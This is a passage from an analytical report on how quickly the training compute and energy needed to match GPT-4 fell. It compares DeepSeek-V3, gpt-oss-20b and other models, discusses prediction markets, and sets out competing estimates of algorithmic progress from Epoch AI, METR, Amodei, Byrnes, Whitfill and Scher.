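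Yi-Lightning has the weakest evidence of the seven models. The case for it rests on its LMArena rating, which was well above the original GPT-4's in late 2024. LMArena voters reward clear and agreeable answers, which developers can improve with little compute after the main training run. One person who drew attention to the model's low compute also thought that much of its success came from this later stage, and that it would probably be worse at predicting text than its rating implied.

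Small models are most likely to fall short of GPT-4 on factual recall. A model has to store facts in its parameters, and longer reasoning can't recover a date or name that it never stored. Even DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored below GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in English, according to DeepSeek (2024). It beat both on the Chinese version, so the choice of training text matters as well as size. The comparison didn't include the original GPT-4, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 recalls fewer facts than GPT-4 did. It does suggest that reasoning tests alone would make smaller models look closer to GPT-4 than they are.

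### DeepSeek-V3's compute

DeepSeek-V3 is the best documented case, because its developer published the number of active parameters, the number of tokens and the chip time. The rule gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3e24 FLOP,

which is 6.4 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

DeepSeek reports that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with American export controls. The main training run took 2.664 million of these, using 2,048 chips for just under two months. Extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

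Dividing 3.3e24 FLOP by 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 3.4e14 FLOP per second for each chip. An H800 can do about 1e15 per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the run achieved roughly 34% of that peak, near the low end of what is typical for large runs. DeepSeek did much of the calculation in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed, and utilisation was about 17% of that higher peak. The claimed chip time therefore doesn't imply unusually high efficiency. If DeepSeek secretly used far more computation, it must also have misreported the model's size or the amount of training text. Anyone can check the size because the model is public, but the amount of text is harder to verify.

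Some people suspected that DeepSeek had lied about its compute. Claims circulated that it had as many as 50,000 H100s, and users of Manifold, a site for betting play money on future events, could bet on the question *Did DeepSeek lie about the GPU compute budget*. The question resolved NO, but this is weak evidence because the rules also called for NO if nobody had proved anything by the closing date. Even if DeepSeek did own 50,000 chips, it could still have trained one model on 2,048 of them.

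The saving looks larger against a more recent model. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 used a tenth of the compute of the next best open model, Llama 3. But this compares an unusually efficient design with an unusually conservative one from another developer at about the same time, so only part of the difference can count as progress since GPT-4.

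### Whether compute had fallen tenfold in two years

In early 2025, about two years after GPT-4's release, two people argued online about whether anyone had matched it with a tenth of the compute. One doubted that efficiency gains were reliable over periods longer than about 18 months, and had offered to bet on it. The other replied that the bet was already settled because DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, were clearly better than GPT-4 at programming and other multi-step tasks. He had first thought that DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of GPT-4's compute, then corrected this to about a sixth.

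The sceptic objected that a gain of 3.5× a year should have produced a ninefold saving in compute over the 21 months between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and that the 4.6× a year assumed in some forecasts should have produced a saving of about 14×. DeepSeek-V3 fell short of both, even though it was the biggest jump in efficiency for two years. He added that GPT-4 had used compute inefficiently, which made later models look better by comparison, and that DeepSeek had probably trained on the outputs of stronger models. His opponent replied that GPT-4 had been efficient for its time, given how long competitors took to match it, and that DeepSeek-V3 performed much better than GPT-4.

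If the leaks are right, OpenAI divided GPT-4's training compute sensibly between model size and the number of training tokens. Training on 13 trillion tokens with 2.1e25 FLOP implies about 270 billion active parameters. As a rough check, the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a reducible loss of 0.084 nats for that combination, against 0.083 for the best possible split of the same compute. The difference is equivalent to about 10% of the compute. GPT-4's architecture and data may still have been inefficient.

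By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V3 used its training compute less efficiently, because it was trained on about 400 tokens for every active parameter. For a dense model of that size, the formula implies that a better split between parameters and training tokens would have reached the same loss with less than half the compute. The actual excess is probably smaller, because the formula ignores the 634 billion parameters that are inactive for any given token but still add to what the model can learn. DeepSeek accepted some extra training compute in exchange for a model that takes less compute to run. A developer who cared only about training compute could probably have come closer to a tenfold saving with the same methods.

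The sceptic was right on the literal question, at least by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, because a saving of 6.4× over 21 months is just under 3× a year. But the margin is well within the uncertainty about GPT-4's compute. If the rumour that implies 3.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4 is right, DeepSeek-V3 used slightly less than a tenth as much. The 6.4× figure also understates the efficiency gain, because DeepSeek-V3 is better than GPT-4. DeepSeek could have matched GPT-4 with a weaker model, and nobody knows how much less compute that would have taken.

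The argument soon became less important. By August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4's release, gpt-oss-20b had matched GPT-4 with far less than a tenth of the training compute on almost any assumption, if one overlooks its scoring a point lower on MMLU. In late 2024, a participant in a similar debate had argued against very large gains because no model trained with 2e23 FLOP came anywhere near Llama 3.1 405B. That was a fair point at the time. Gpt-oss-20b used only slightly more compute than that, though a small reasoning model's test scores don't prove that it would predict text as well as Llama does. Such models probably owe much of their ability to distillation from larger models, and rates of progress fitted to them vary widely depending on how one accounts for this.

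### The energy markets

Manifold traders were betting on similar questions before DeepSeek-V3 existed, though those questions concerned energy rather than FLOP. One market, *Will a language model comparable to GPT-4 be trained*, was on whether a model at least comparable to GPT-4 would be trained by 2028 with only about a tenth of the energy used to train GPT-4. Traders put the probability at 83% in September 2024. It had risen to 92% by January 2025, when the market had 24 traders, and was still 92% in May.

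One trader cited three trends: algorithmic efficiency doubling every nine months, the energy efficiency of the best chips doubling every three years, and the cost of computation halving every two years. Only the first two affect energy. Together they halve the energy needed every 7.2 months and cut it tenfold in almost exactly two years. DeepSeek-V3 arrived 21 months after GPT-4, so the two-year figure was about right. However, the trader expected the tenfold cut to take three years and was unsure whether the algorithmic trend applied at all.

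A stricter question, which required a hundredth of the energy by 2026, stood at 83% on Manifold in July 2025, while the easier 2028 question was still at 92%. There is some reason to doubt these probabilities. On the same day, traders gave only 82% to an open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by the end of 2025, seven months after DeepSeek-V3 had provided one. Probabilities that stay below 100% after the event has apparently happened may reflect doubts about who will judge the question, or a lack of interest among people betting play money. The 2028 question was also very loosely worded. A result within roughly a factor of ten of the threshold would count, so a model that used as much energy as GPT-4 could in principle have qualified.

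One prediction market with a 2026 deadline was on whether an LLM as good as GPT-4 would be trained with one-tenth of the energy. Its creator estimated GPT-4's training energy at 50 to 60 million kWh, which set the limit at 5 to 6 million. Early traders expected much of the saving to come from better hardware. One put the gain from newer chips alone at about 4×. Another cited a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Blackwell, its next generation of chips, could train GPT-4 on 4 megawatts. Because that is a rate of energy use, the total depends on how long training lasts. At 4 megawatts, a run would have to finish within 52 to 62 days to stay under the limit.

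The creator later deleted the account, so traders had to ask the moderators to settle both 2026 questions. For the one-tenth question, a trader proposed DeepSeek-V3 and multiplied its 2.788 million chip-hours by 350 W, which gives 0.98 million kWh. He doubled this to allow for cooling and other equipment, and concluded that the training run used at most 2 million kWh.

The 350 W figure is probably too low. It is the rating of the H800 plug-in card, but DeepSeek probably used the version built into eight-chip servers, which is rated at 700 W. The rest of the server and the building also draw power. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions, using the creator's more exact figure of 57.5 million kWh for GPT-4's energy.

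| Assumption for each chip | Power, all included | DeepSeek-V3's energy | Share of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 W, doubled for overheads | 0.70 kW | 1.95 million kWh | 3.4% |
| 1,500 W peak, 70% average use | 1.05 kW | 2.9 million kWh | 5.1% |
| An eighth of a 10.2 kW server, plus 18% for the building | 1.50 kW | 4.2 million kWh | 7.3% |

The second row uses numbers from Epoch AI's estimate of the energy used by a ChatGPT query, which assumed 1,500 W per H100. The 70% comes from chips that answer users' questions, and the figure may be higher for chips used in training. The third row uses the maximum power draw of a whole server, so it is close to an upper limit. DeepSeek-V3 stays below 5 million kWh even in that row, so YES was the right answer, but the margin is much smaller than the trader claimed.

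The comparison also depends on the unit. In the third row, DeepSeek-V3 used about a fourteenth of the energy that GPT-4 did, but between a sixth and a seventh of the training compute. The remaining factor of about two came from newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 therefore met a one-tenth threshold in energy that it would have missed in FLOP, so the market's outcome is not evidence of a tenfold gain in compute efficiency.

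For the question about matching GPT-4 with one-hundredth of the energy, a trader proposed gpt-oss-20b. Its training took 210,000 chip-hours, or 26,250 hours on an eight-chip server. At 10.2 kW per server, plus 18% for the building, it used 0.32 million kWh, or 0.55% of GPT-4's energy. This calculation already used the more cautious power figure, so it needs no correction. It was less clear whether the model was as good as GPT-4. The trader listed large leads in mathematics, science and programming and described its 85.3% on MMLU as rough parity. Someone else asked whether to include the energy used to train an older model and have it write text for the new one. Including it could change the answer, because the result was below the threshold by a factor of less than two. The moderators appear to have settled both questions as YES.

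Traders were much less confident that a change of architecture would produce an efficient model at GPT-4's level. In October 2025, they put the probability at 9% in *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released*, a market about a design called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM).

### Smaller models and consumer hardware

The best models also stopped growing after GPT-4. The largest had gone from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, if the leaks are right. Erdil calculated that the same trend would have led to nearly 10 trillion by the end of 2024, but the leading models shrank instead. He estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion.

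OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' sizes, so Erdil estimated them from prices and speeds. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with at most 55 for Turbo. A model has to be fairly small to run that fast at that price, and Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, though he thought this could be wrong by a factor of two either way.

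Erdil gave other reasons why models had shrunk, besides commercial pressure and the Chinchilla result. Small models could learn from the outputs of large ones. Reasoning models also made slow generation more of a nuisance, because they may write ten tokens of working for each token the user sees. He did not expect frontier models to keep shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

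Models that only have to match GPT-4 don't need to keep growing, and their size is often limited by the memory of a single chip. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming chip that costs under $2,500, has 32 gigabytes of memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes. Rounding each parameter to half a byte shrinks the model to 16 gigabytes, so it fits, but usually makes it slightly less accurate. GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters would need 900 gigabytes even after this rounding.

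Epoch AI found that by August 2025 the best models that fit on such a chip matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, one percentage point less than OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

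Models that can run on a consumer chip took a little longer to match GPT-4 itself. In Epoch AI's data, the first to beat it on both GPQA Diamond and LMArena was Google's Gemma 2 27B in June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4's release. It led narrowly, by 36% to 31% on GPQA Diamond's science questions and by 1,286 to 1,275 in LMArena ratings. Within nine months, Gemma 3 27B, which has the same number of parameters, increased the LMArena lead from 11 points to 88.

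How small a GPT-4-level model can be depends heavily on the test. In the same data, the smallest model to beat GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a science test with a low bar, is Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, which has 4.2 billion parameters and scores 61.1%. The smallest to beat it on LMArena is gpt-oss-20b, which has 22 billion parameters, about five times as many, although many of the tiny models have no rating there.

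In 2026 the smallest serious candidate for matching GPT-4 is probably Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone. The investor Tunguz wrote that it matches GPT-4o, and that the number of parameters needed for GPT-4o's score on HumanEval had fallen 450-fold in 23 months. The 450 looks wrong because it matches the result of dividing 1.8 trillion parameters, the size attributed to the original GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o, by the 4 billion that the phone model's name suggests. Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o gives a reduction of about 50-fold. HumanEval is also a single test of short programs, so it doesn't measure factual recall, where a model this small is likely to be weakest.

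Among models near GPT-4's level with published chip-hours, gpt-oss-20b is still the cheapest to train. Its 210,000 hours would cost about $420,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. Someone has probably trained a comparable model for less since then, but the newer rankings are a poor guide to which one. One widely cited index combines many benchmarks that suit the models of 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this index and noted that models from 2023, such as GPT-4, score so low on it that their order is mostly noise.

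Downloadable models of any size follow the frontier more closely than those that fit on one consumer chip. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put their average lag at around three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI later measured four months for the period since January 2026. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expected a model running on one RTX 5090 to match GLM 5.2, a large open model of 2026, in roughly 18 months. That is longer than the 6 to 12 months Epoch AI found for consumer chips a year earlier, even though GLM 5.2 was already some months behind the best closed models.

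## The case for a steady gain of about three times a year

Forecasters want a rate of improvement, but the models that caught up with GPT-4 provide only scattered data points. The best-known estimate of the rate comes from researchers who think gains from better methods compound. In their view, many groups find improvements, most of them small, which together cut the compute needed for a given result by a similar percentage each year. They put the cut at about threefold a year for the decade before GPT-4, so threefold a year is also the natural guess for the years up to 2026.

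### Adding time to the scaling law

The figure of three times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results for more than 400 models published between 2012 and 2023, from about 200 papers and 25 tests of their own. The analysis needed each model's test loss, publication date, parameter count and amount of training text, which they had for 231 of the models. The tests measured how well each model predicted passages from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text.

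They then took the Chinchilla formula and supposed that each parameter and each token is worth more in later years. If Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year, then

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀)),

where g and h are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The loss becomes

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β.

Under this formula, a model from 2022 has a lower loss than a model from 2018 with the same number of parameters and tokens. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years. Fitting the formula means finding the values of g, h and the other constants that best reproduce the observed losses. The main fit used at most three models from any one paper, because several similar models from the same paper could make the result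 look more certain than it was. This limit excluded about 50 of the 231 models. The fit can separate the effect of time from the effect of scale only because some models from the same year differ in size and some models of similar size come from different years.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. They tested each one by leaving out a model, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing model's loss. Their preferred version lets A and B differ between test sets and drops E, which could not be estimated reliably from the data. It explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out losses. It gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3, which Epoch AI rounds to 8 months and 5 to 14. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

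A halving time of 8.4 months is a gain of 2.7× a year, or roughly three times, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.4×. Epoch AI has since used updated data to publish a much wider interval, 1.5× to 64× a year, with the same central figure of 3×. It also reports a bug in the original code that hardly changed the numbers.

The steady rate is mostly an assumption. To test it, Ho and colleagues let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017. When they placed the change at the start of any other year, the later rate was only slightly faster, and they warn that they had too little data to detect modest changes. A constant rate fits the data about as well as anything else they tried, but that doesn't show that the rate was constant.

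### How much came from compute

People who accept the 3× figure don't generally think better methods were the main reason models improved. Ho and colleagues project that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years. Together, the two gains multiply to a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute, and actual compute accounts for a little under two thirds of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

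A second calculation gives compute a larger share of the improvement. Ho and colleagues compared pairs of models, such as a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, and used Shapley values to divide the improvement between causes. This method averages what each cause contributes when the causes are added one at a time in every possible order. Scaling of models and data accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement, and algorithms for 5 to 40%. The share due to algorithms was about 41% between the 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but only about 13% between an early 2018 transformer and Gopher in 2021. They interpret this drop as the result of faster growth in spending on compute, rather than slower progress in algorithms.

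Two innovations were large enough to measure separately. The transformer was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute (interval 3.3 to 46), or nearly two years of ordinary progress. The Chinchilla advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data was equivalent to another 8 to 16 months. Everything else accounts for roughly six of the nine years, which is consistent with many small improvements. A rival explanation, discussed later, is that what the method measures as a stream of new algorithms is actually the growing benefit of a few changes that help more at larger scale.

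Ho and colleagues themselves distrust the 22,000 figure. They observed no saving even half that large in their data, and they say their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods could make a tiny model match a huge one. Newer models also tend to be bigger, so the data can't cleanly separate the effects of date and scale. When they checked the result on models other than transformers, they got a similar halving time of 8.8 months, but the interval was so wide that it included the possibility that methods were getting worse.

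### What the rate predicts for GPT-4

At 3× a year, matching GPT-4 would take about 1e24 FLOP by the end of 2025, the 22-fold cut calculated earlier. Under the original interval, the cut could be anywhere from fivefold to about 180-fold, which would put the compute needed between 4e24 and 1.2e23 FLOP. The later interval is too wide to be useful here. At 64× a year, 2e20 FLOP would have been enough by the end of 2025, less than a tenth of the largest budget in the Chinchilla team's fixed-budget experiments.

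The table compares a constant 3× a year with the models that had reached roughly GPT-4's level by then.

| Model | Months after GPT-4 | Saving predicted at 3× a year | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Lightning | 19 | 5.7× | about 10× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 6.8× | 1.3× to 5× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21 | 6.8× | 6.4× |
| Phi-4 | 21 | 6.8× | 6× to 23× |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 9× | 3× to 13× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25 | 9.9× | 29× to 117× |
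| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 14× | 56× to 93× |

DeepSeek-V3 fits a gain of about three times a year almost exactly, or implies a somewhat faster gain if one allows for its lead over GPT-4. The two small reasoning models used roughly 3 to 12 times less compute than that rate predicts. They don't refute the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which covers how well models predict text after the main training run and leaves out later training such as that which teaches a model to reason. But they do show that the estimate is a poor guide to how little compute someone would need to match GPT-4's test scores in 2025, at least if a reasoning model counts as a match.

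The table is also somewhat selective. It lists models that people noticed because they were unusually good for their size, whereas the fitted rate describes something closer to the typical model.

### A shared gain among 809 models

Mertens and colleagues separate typical progress from unusual efficiency. The regression described earlier, which fits the log-odds of a model's MMLU-Pro score to the logarithm of its compute, also includes an effect for the period in which the model appeared and an effect for its developer. The period effect captures progress shared by everyone, and the developer effect captures what the paper calls "secret sauce". The remaining variation is specific to the individual model.

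An effect in log-odds becomes a compute multiplier by comparing it with the slope for compute:

multiplier = 10^(effect / slope).

The effect for July 2024 to March 2025, measured against October 2022 to September 2023, is 0.692. Dividing it by the slope of 0.789 gives 0.877, so a model from the earlier period would have needed 10^0.877, or 7.5, times as much compute to get the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19.5 months apart, which makes the shared gain about 3.5× a year. This is close to the older estimate, although it comes from newer models and a different kind of test. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gain was 11×, or about 4.4× a year.

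The middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, weakens this agreement. Its effect is 0.702, slightly higher than the last period's, so the whole gain came in the first ten or eleven months, with none in the nine months after that. These figures show no sign of a steady rise, though the margins of error are wide enough that one is still possible.

The result also depends heavily on which models go into the regression. Mertens and colleagues reran it for ten major developers, then for the smaller and larger halves of those developers' models, and the same conversion gives very different rates for each.

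| Sample | Models | Gain from first to last period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 7.5× | 3.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 51× | 11× |

The estimates in the second and third rows are statistically indistinguishable from no gain. The last row is so high partly because the slope for compute is much flatter in that sample, and dividing by a smaller slope inflates the multiplier. No single row, including the first, deserves much weight.

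Differences between developers were larger than the shared gain. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times, and the largest advantage was 61-fold. The 41-fold spread between individual models, described earlier, is in addition to these differences. The shared rate alone is therefore not enough to forecast when somebody will first match GPT-4 with little compute, because the first to do so will probably be an efficient developer with a model that is unusually efficient even for that developer.

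This is also why Mertens and colleagues get such different answers at the frontier and below it. At the frontier, they attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2% after correcting for guessing, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two, enough to explain more than the whole improvement. GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, but scaling remained the main cause when the researchers repeated the analysis without the proprietary models whose compute came from that source. The comparison starts from Llama 2 even though GPT-4, a stronger model, came out in the same period. Starting from GPT-4 would have given a much smaller rise in both compute and score.

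They also looked for the smallest model that could score 15%, again after correcting for guessing. Google's Flan UL2 reached that score with about 1.3e23 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with about 2.5e21, or 50 times less. Shared progress and the developer's own advantage contributed about equally to this reduction. When they included small developers, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold.

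A model had already passed that score by January 2023. Over the 26 months from then to March 2025, a 50-fold saving works out to about 6× a year and an 8,000-fold saving to about 63×. Both rates are far above 3.5× because a search for the smallest successful model selects the best developers and the luckiest training runs. As more people release models, the luckiest run tends to get luckier even if the typical method doesn't improve. A score of 15% is also far below GPT-4's level. But the GPT-4 question is about a fixed threshold too, so some of this extra saving belongs in the forecast. Estimates that track fixed thresholds using models from 2023 to 2025 exceed 3× partly for the same reason.

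### An estimate from the length of tasks

A third estimate, which gives about the same figure, is based on the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked how much of that growth was not explained by compute.

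They first needed to know what compute does when the method stays the same. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families each contain several sizes of model trained in much the same way, and across them the horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.45. The rest is subtraction:

growth of efficiency = (growth of horizon) / 0.45 − growth of compute,

with all growth rates in logarithms. A rough version of the sum goes like this. Doubling every seven months is 3.3× a year. To get that from compute alone, with the method unchanged, would take about 14 times more compute each year. If training compute actually grew about 4.5× a year, methods must have supplied the remaining factor of 3. With their own data, Whitfill and colleagues got 3.5×, with a 95% interval of about 2× to 37×.

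This estimate is useful because it includes post-training and measures something closer to useful work than the loss on Wikipedia. Its weak point is the exponent, because they inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama ones less carefully than METR usually does. If the exponent were 0.40, the rough calculation above would give a gain of over 4× a year, and if it were 0.50, about 2.4×. They caution that two model families are not much evidence to base it on.

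Their theory also gives a reason why the rate might have been steady, and when it would change. They suppose that progress in methods depends on the compute available for experiments, so efficiency grows at a constant rate as long as that compute does. If the growth rate of that compute halved, progress in methods would eventually slow by half too. This makes little difference up to the end of 2025, but it means the gain need not stay at 3× a year.

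### Amodei's four times a year

In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the rate was about 4× a year. He started from the 1.68× that Hernandez and Brown had found for image recognition and thought that progress had probably sped up a lot since. He added that the older figure left out hardware and how efficiently programs use it. Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”* reported that he considered DeepSeek's models in line with such a fall in costs. Amodei's access to Anthropic's unpublished results is a reason to take his guess seriously, but he gave no calculation.

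Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that the 4× figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then raise it back to 60%, which they might fairly call a 1.5× compute multiplier. But an outsider who sees more chips running at the same 60% utilisation will already have counted the whole improvement as growth in compute, so multiplying that growth by 1.5 would count the improvement twice.

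His other example is a new chip that can calculate with less precise numbers. Engineers adapt the training program to use these numbers without losing much accuracy, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.3. The new chip's higher speed per dollar already includes this saving, though it may look like a better method to people inside the company. Byrnes adds that such gains are limited, since no one can use more than 100% of a chip.

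Utilisation does seem to have changed little. One of Byrnes's readers gave figures for large training runs between 2019 and 2025, all between 30% and 55%. The reader offered them as an objection to Byrnes's first draft, which had credited such engineering with a bigger saving, but they support his point about Amodei. Much of the engineering went into keeping utilisation steady as clusters grew.

Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, also finds the total implausible. Seven years at 4× a year is a factor of about 16,000, and he thinks improvements to the learning algorithm since the transformer account for less than 10×, not counting better data and longer context. Another reader pointed out that Amodei was guessing the rate in 2025 and had not claimed it for the whole period. Byrnes reworded the passage but still thinks Amodei's remarks imply a gain of at least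 3,000× over the seven years. That seems to read too much into a loose sentence, though the objection about double counting doesn't depend on that reading.

Estimates of the gains in matching GPT-4 need to keep dollars and FLOP separate. The FLOP count under the 6ND rule doesn't depend on how fast the chips are or how much of the time they are busy, so neither of Byrnes's examples would reduce the compute needed to match GPT-4. Byrnes cites Epoch AI's estimate that computation per dollar improves by about 30% a year. If Amodei's 4× includes that improvement, dividing it out leaves about 3.1×. The DeepSeek-V3 figures are consistent with this, since its 6.4-fold saving in FLOP becomes about tenfold in dollars over 21 months, or 3.7× a year. Amodei and Ho and colleagues may therefore be describing nearly the same trend in different units, though this is only suggestive because Amodei's figure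 is a guess.

### Whether laboratories' choices bias the fit

The most damaging criticism of the 3× estimate is that the formula of Ho and colleagues assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. In reality, some have better methods than others, and each decides how much compute and data to use knowing how good its own methods are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed that this can make the estimate too high or too low.

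The laboratories with the most money and data may also have the best methods. If so, the fit would overestimate the effect of data by including the benefit of those methods. Because datasets grow every year, too much of each year's improvement would then be attributed to their growth and too little to better methods, so true progress would be faster than 3× a year.

The opposite is also possible. A laboratory with excellent methods may be able to release the leading model without a huge dataset, while a rival with worse methods needs one to keep up. The fit would then underestimate the effect of data and attribute the resulting improvement to the passage of time, so progress would be slower than estimated.

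Whitfill used a simulation to test the size of the effect. He kept the actual dataset sizes and dates, simulated losses with data efficiency growing by 45% a year, and varied the correlation between a laboratory's methods and its data. The estimated growth was 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. Whitfill notes that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

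He had one clue about the direction of the error. In controlled experiments, where the method is the same for every run, the exponent for data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. They divide by this exponent to calculate the rate of progress, so if it is nine times too small, the logarithm of the yearly gain is nine times too large. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would turn 3× a year into about 1.13×, and the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen by less than a third by the end of 2025.

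That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek-V3. The two exponents also aren't quite comparable. The experimental one describes only the reducible loss, whereas Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has no floor and so describes the total loss, which falls more slowly. The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws differ in the same way. Kaplan's has no floor, and its compute exponent is about three times smaller than Chinchilla's, even though both laws came from controlled experiments. Ho and colleagues found that adding a floor made little difference to their halving time. So a good part of the factor of nine probably isn't due to selection. Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass and lists selection as only one of many possible explanations.

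The regression by Mertens and colleagues partly answers the objection, because its developer effects absorb any lasting difference between laboratories. Its estimate for the full sample was still 3.5× a year. But it can't correct for a laboratory whose methods improve at the same time as its budget grows, and the low figures for major developers are a reason not to rely on it too heavily. Whitfill would prefer experiments that assign methods and compute at random, or data in which something unrelated to a laboratory's methods changed its compute.

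Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, replied in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. He conceded that the criticism was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and didn't try to repair the original fit. Instead, he argued that several approaches give rates of several times a year, and he doubted this was a coincidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it might be, because nearly all of the approaches use data on models that laboratories chose to train, and Whitfill's objection applies to those too.

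Ho's other, more direct example compares gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU. Judging by how MMLU scores rose with compute among OpenAI's earlier models, the difference is equivalent to a compute efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. The comparison uses only one company's models and doesn't rely on a trend fitted across laboratories, but gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model.

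His best guess used to be 3× a year. He now puts it at about 10× a year, counting all training, including post-training, and gives an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×.

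## The case that later models catch up ten or more times more cheaply each year

Anson Ho credits fellow researcher Aaron Scher with inspiring the post in which Ho raised his estimate to 10× a year. Scher had studied models released from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that the training compute needed for a given level of performance was falling much faster than threefold a year. He measured catch-up directly, by looking for the model that had reached each level with the least training compute by each date. This suits the GPT-4 question better than a regression over hundreds of models, because the question is about the least compute needed to match GPT-4, not the typical amount. But only a handful of models determine each rate, so one odd model can change it by a factor of ten or more.

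### The least compute needed to reach a score

Scher's analysis, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), combines compute estimates from Epoch AI with scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI.) At the time, the index was an average of ten benchmarks.

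The method starts with a score, say 20. Scher listed every model that had scored at least 20 and had a reasonably reliable compute estimate, in order of release. He kept the first model and then only those that had used less compute than every model before them. He plotted the logarithm of these record-setters' compute against their release dates and fitted a straight line,

log₁₀ C = a − s × t,

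where t is the date in years and a is a constant. The slope s is the number of powers of ten by which the required compute falls each year, so the yearly gain is 10^s. He repeated this for every fifth score up to 65, which only one record-setter had reached.

| Score to reach | Record-setters | Period covered | Yearly gain | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16× | 5 |
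| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× | 0 |
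| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 5.7× | 0 |

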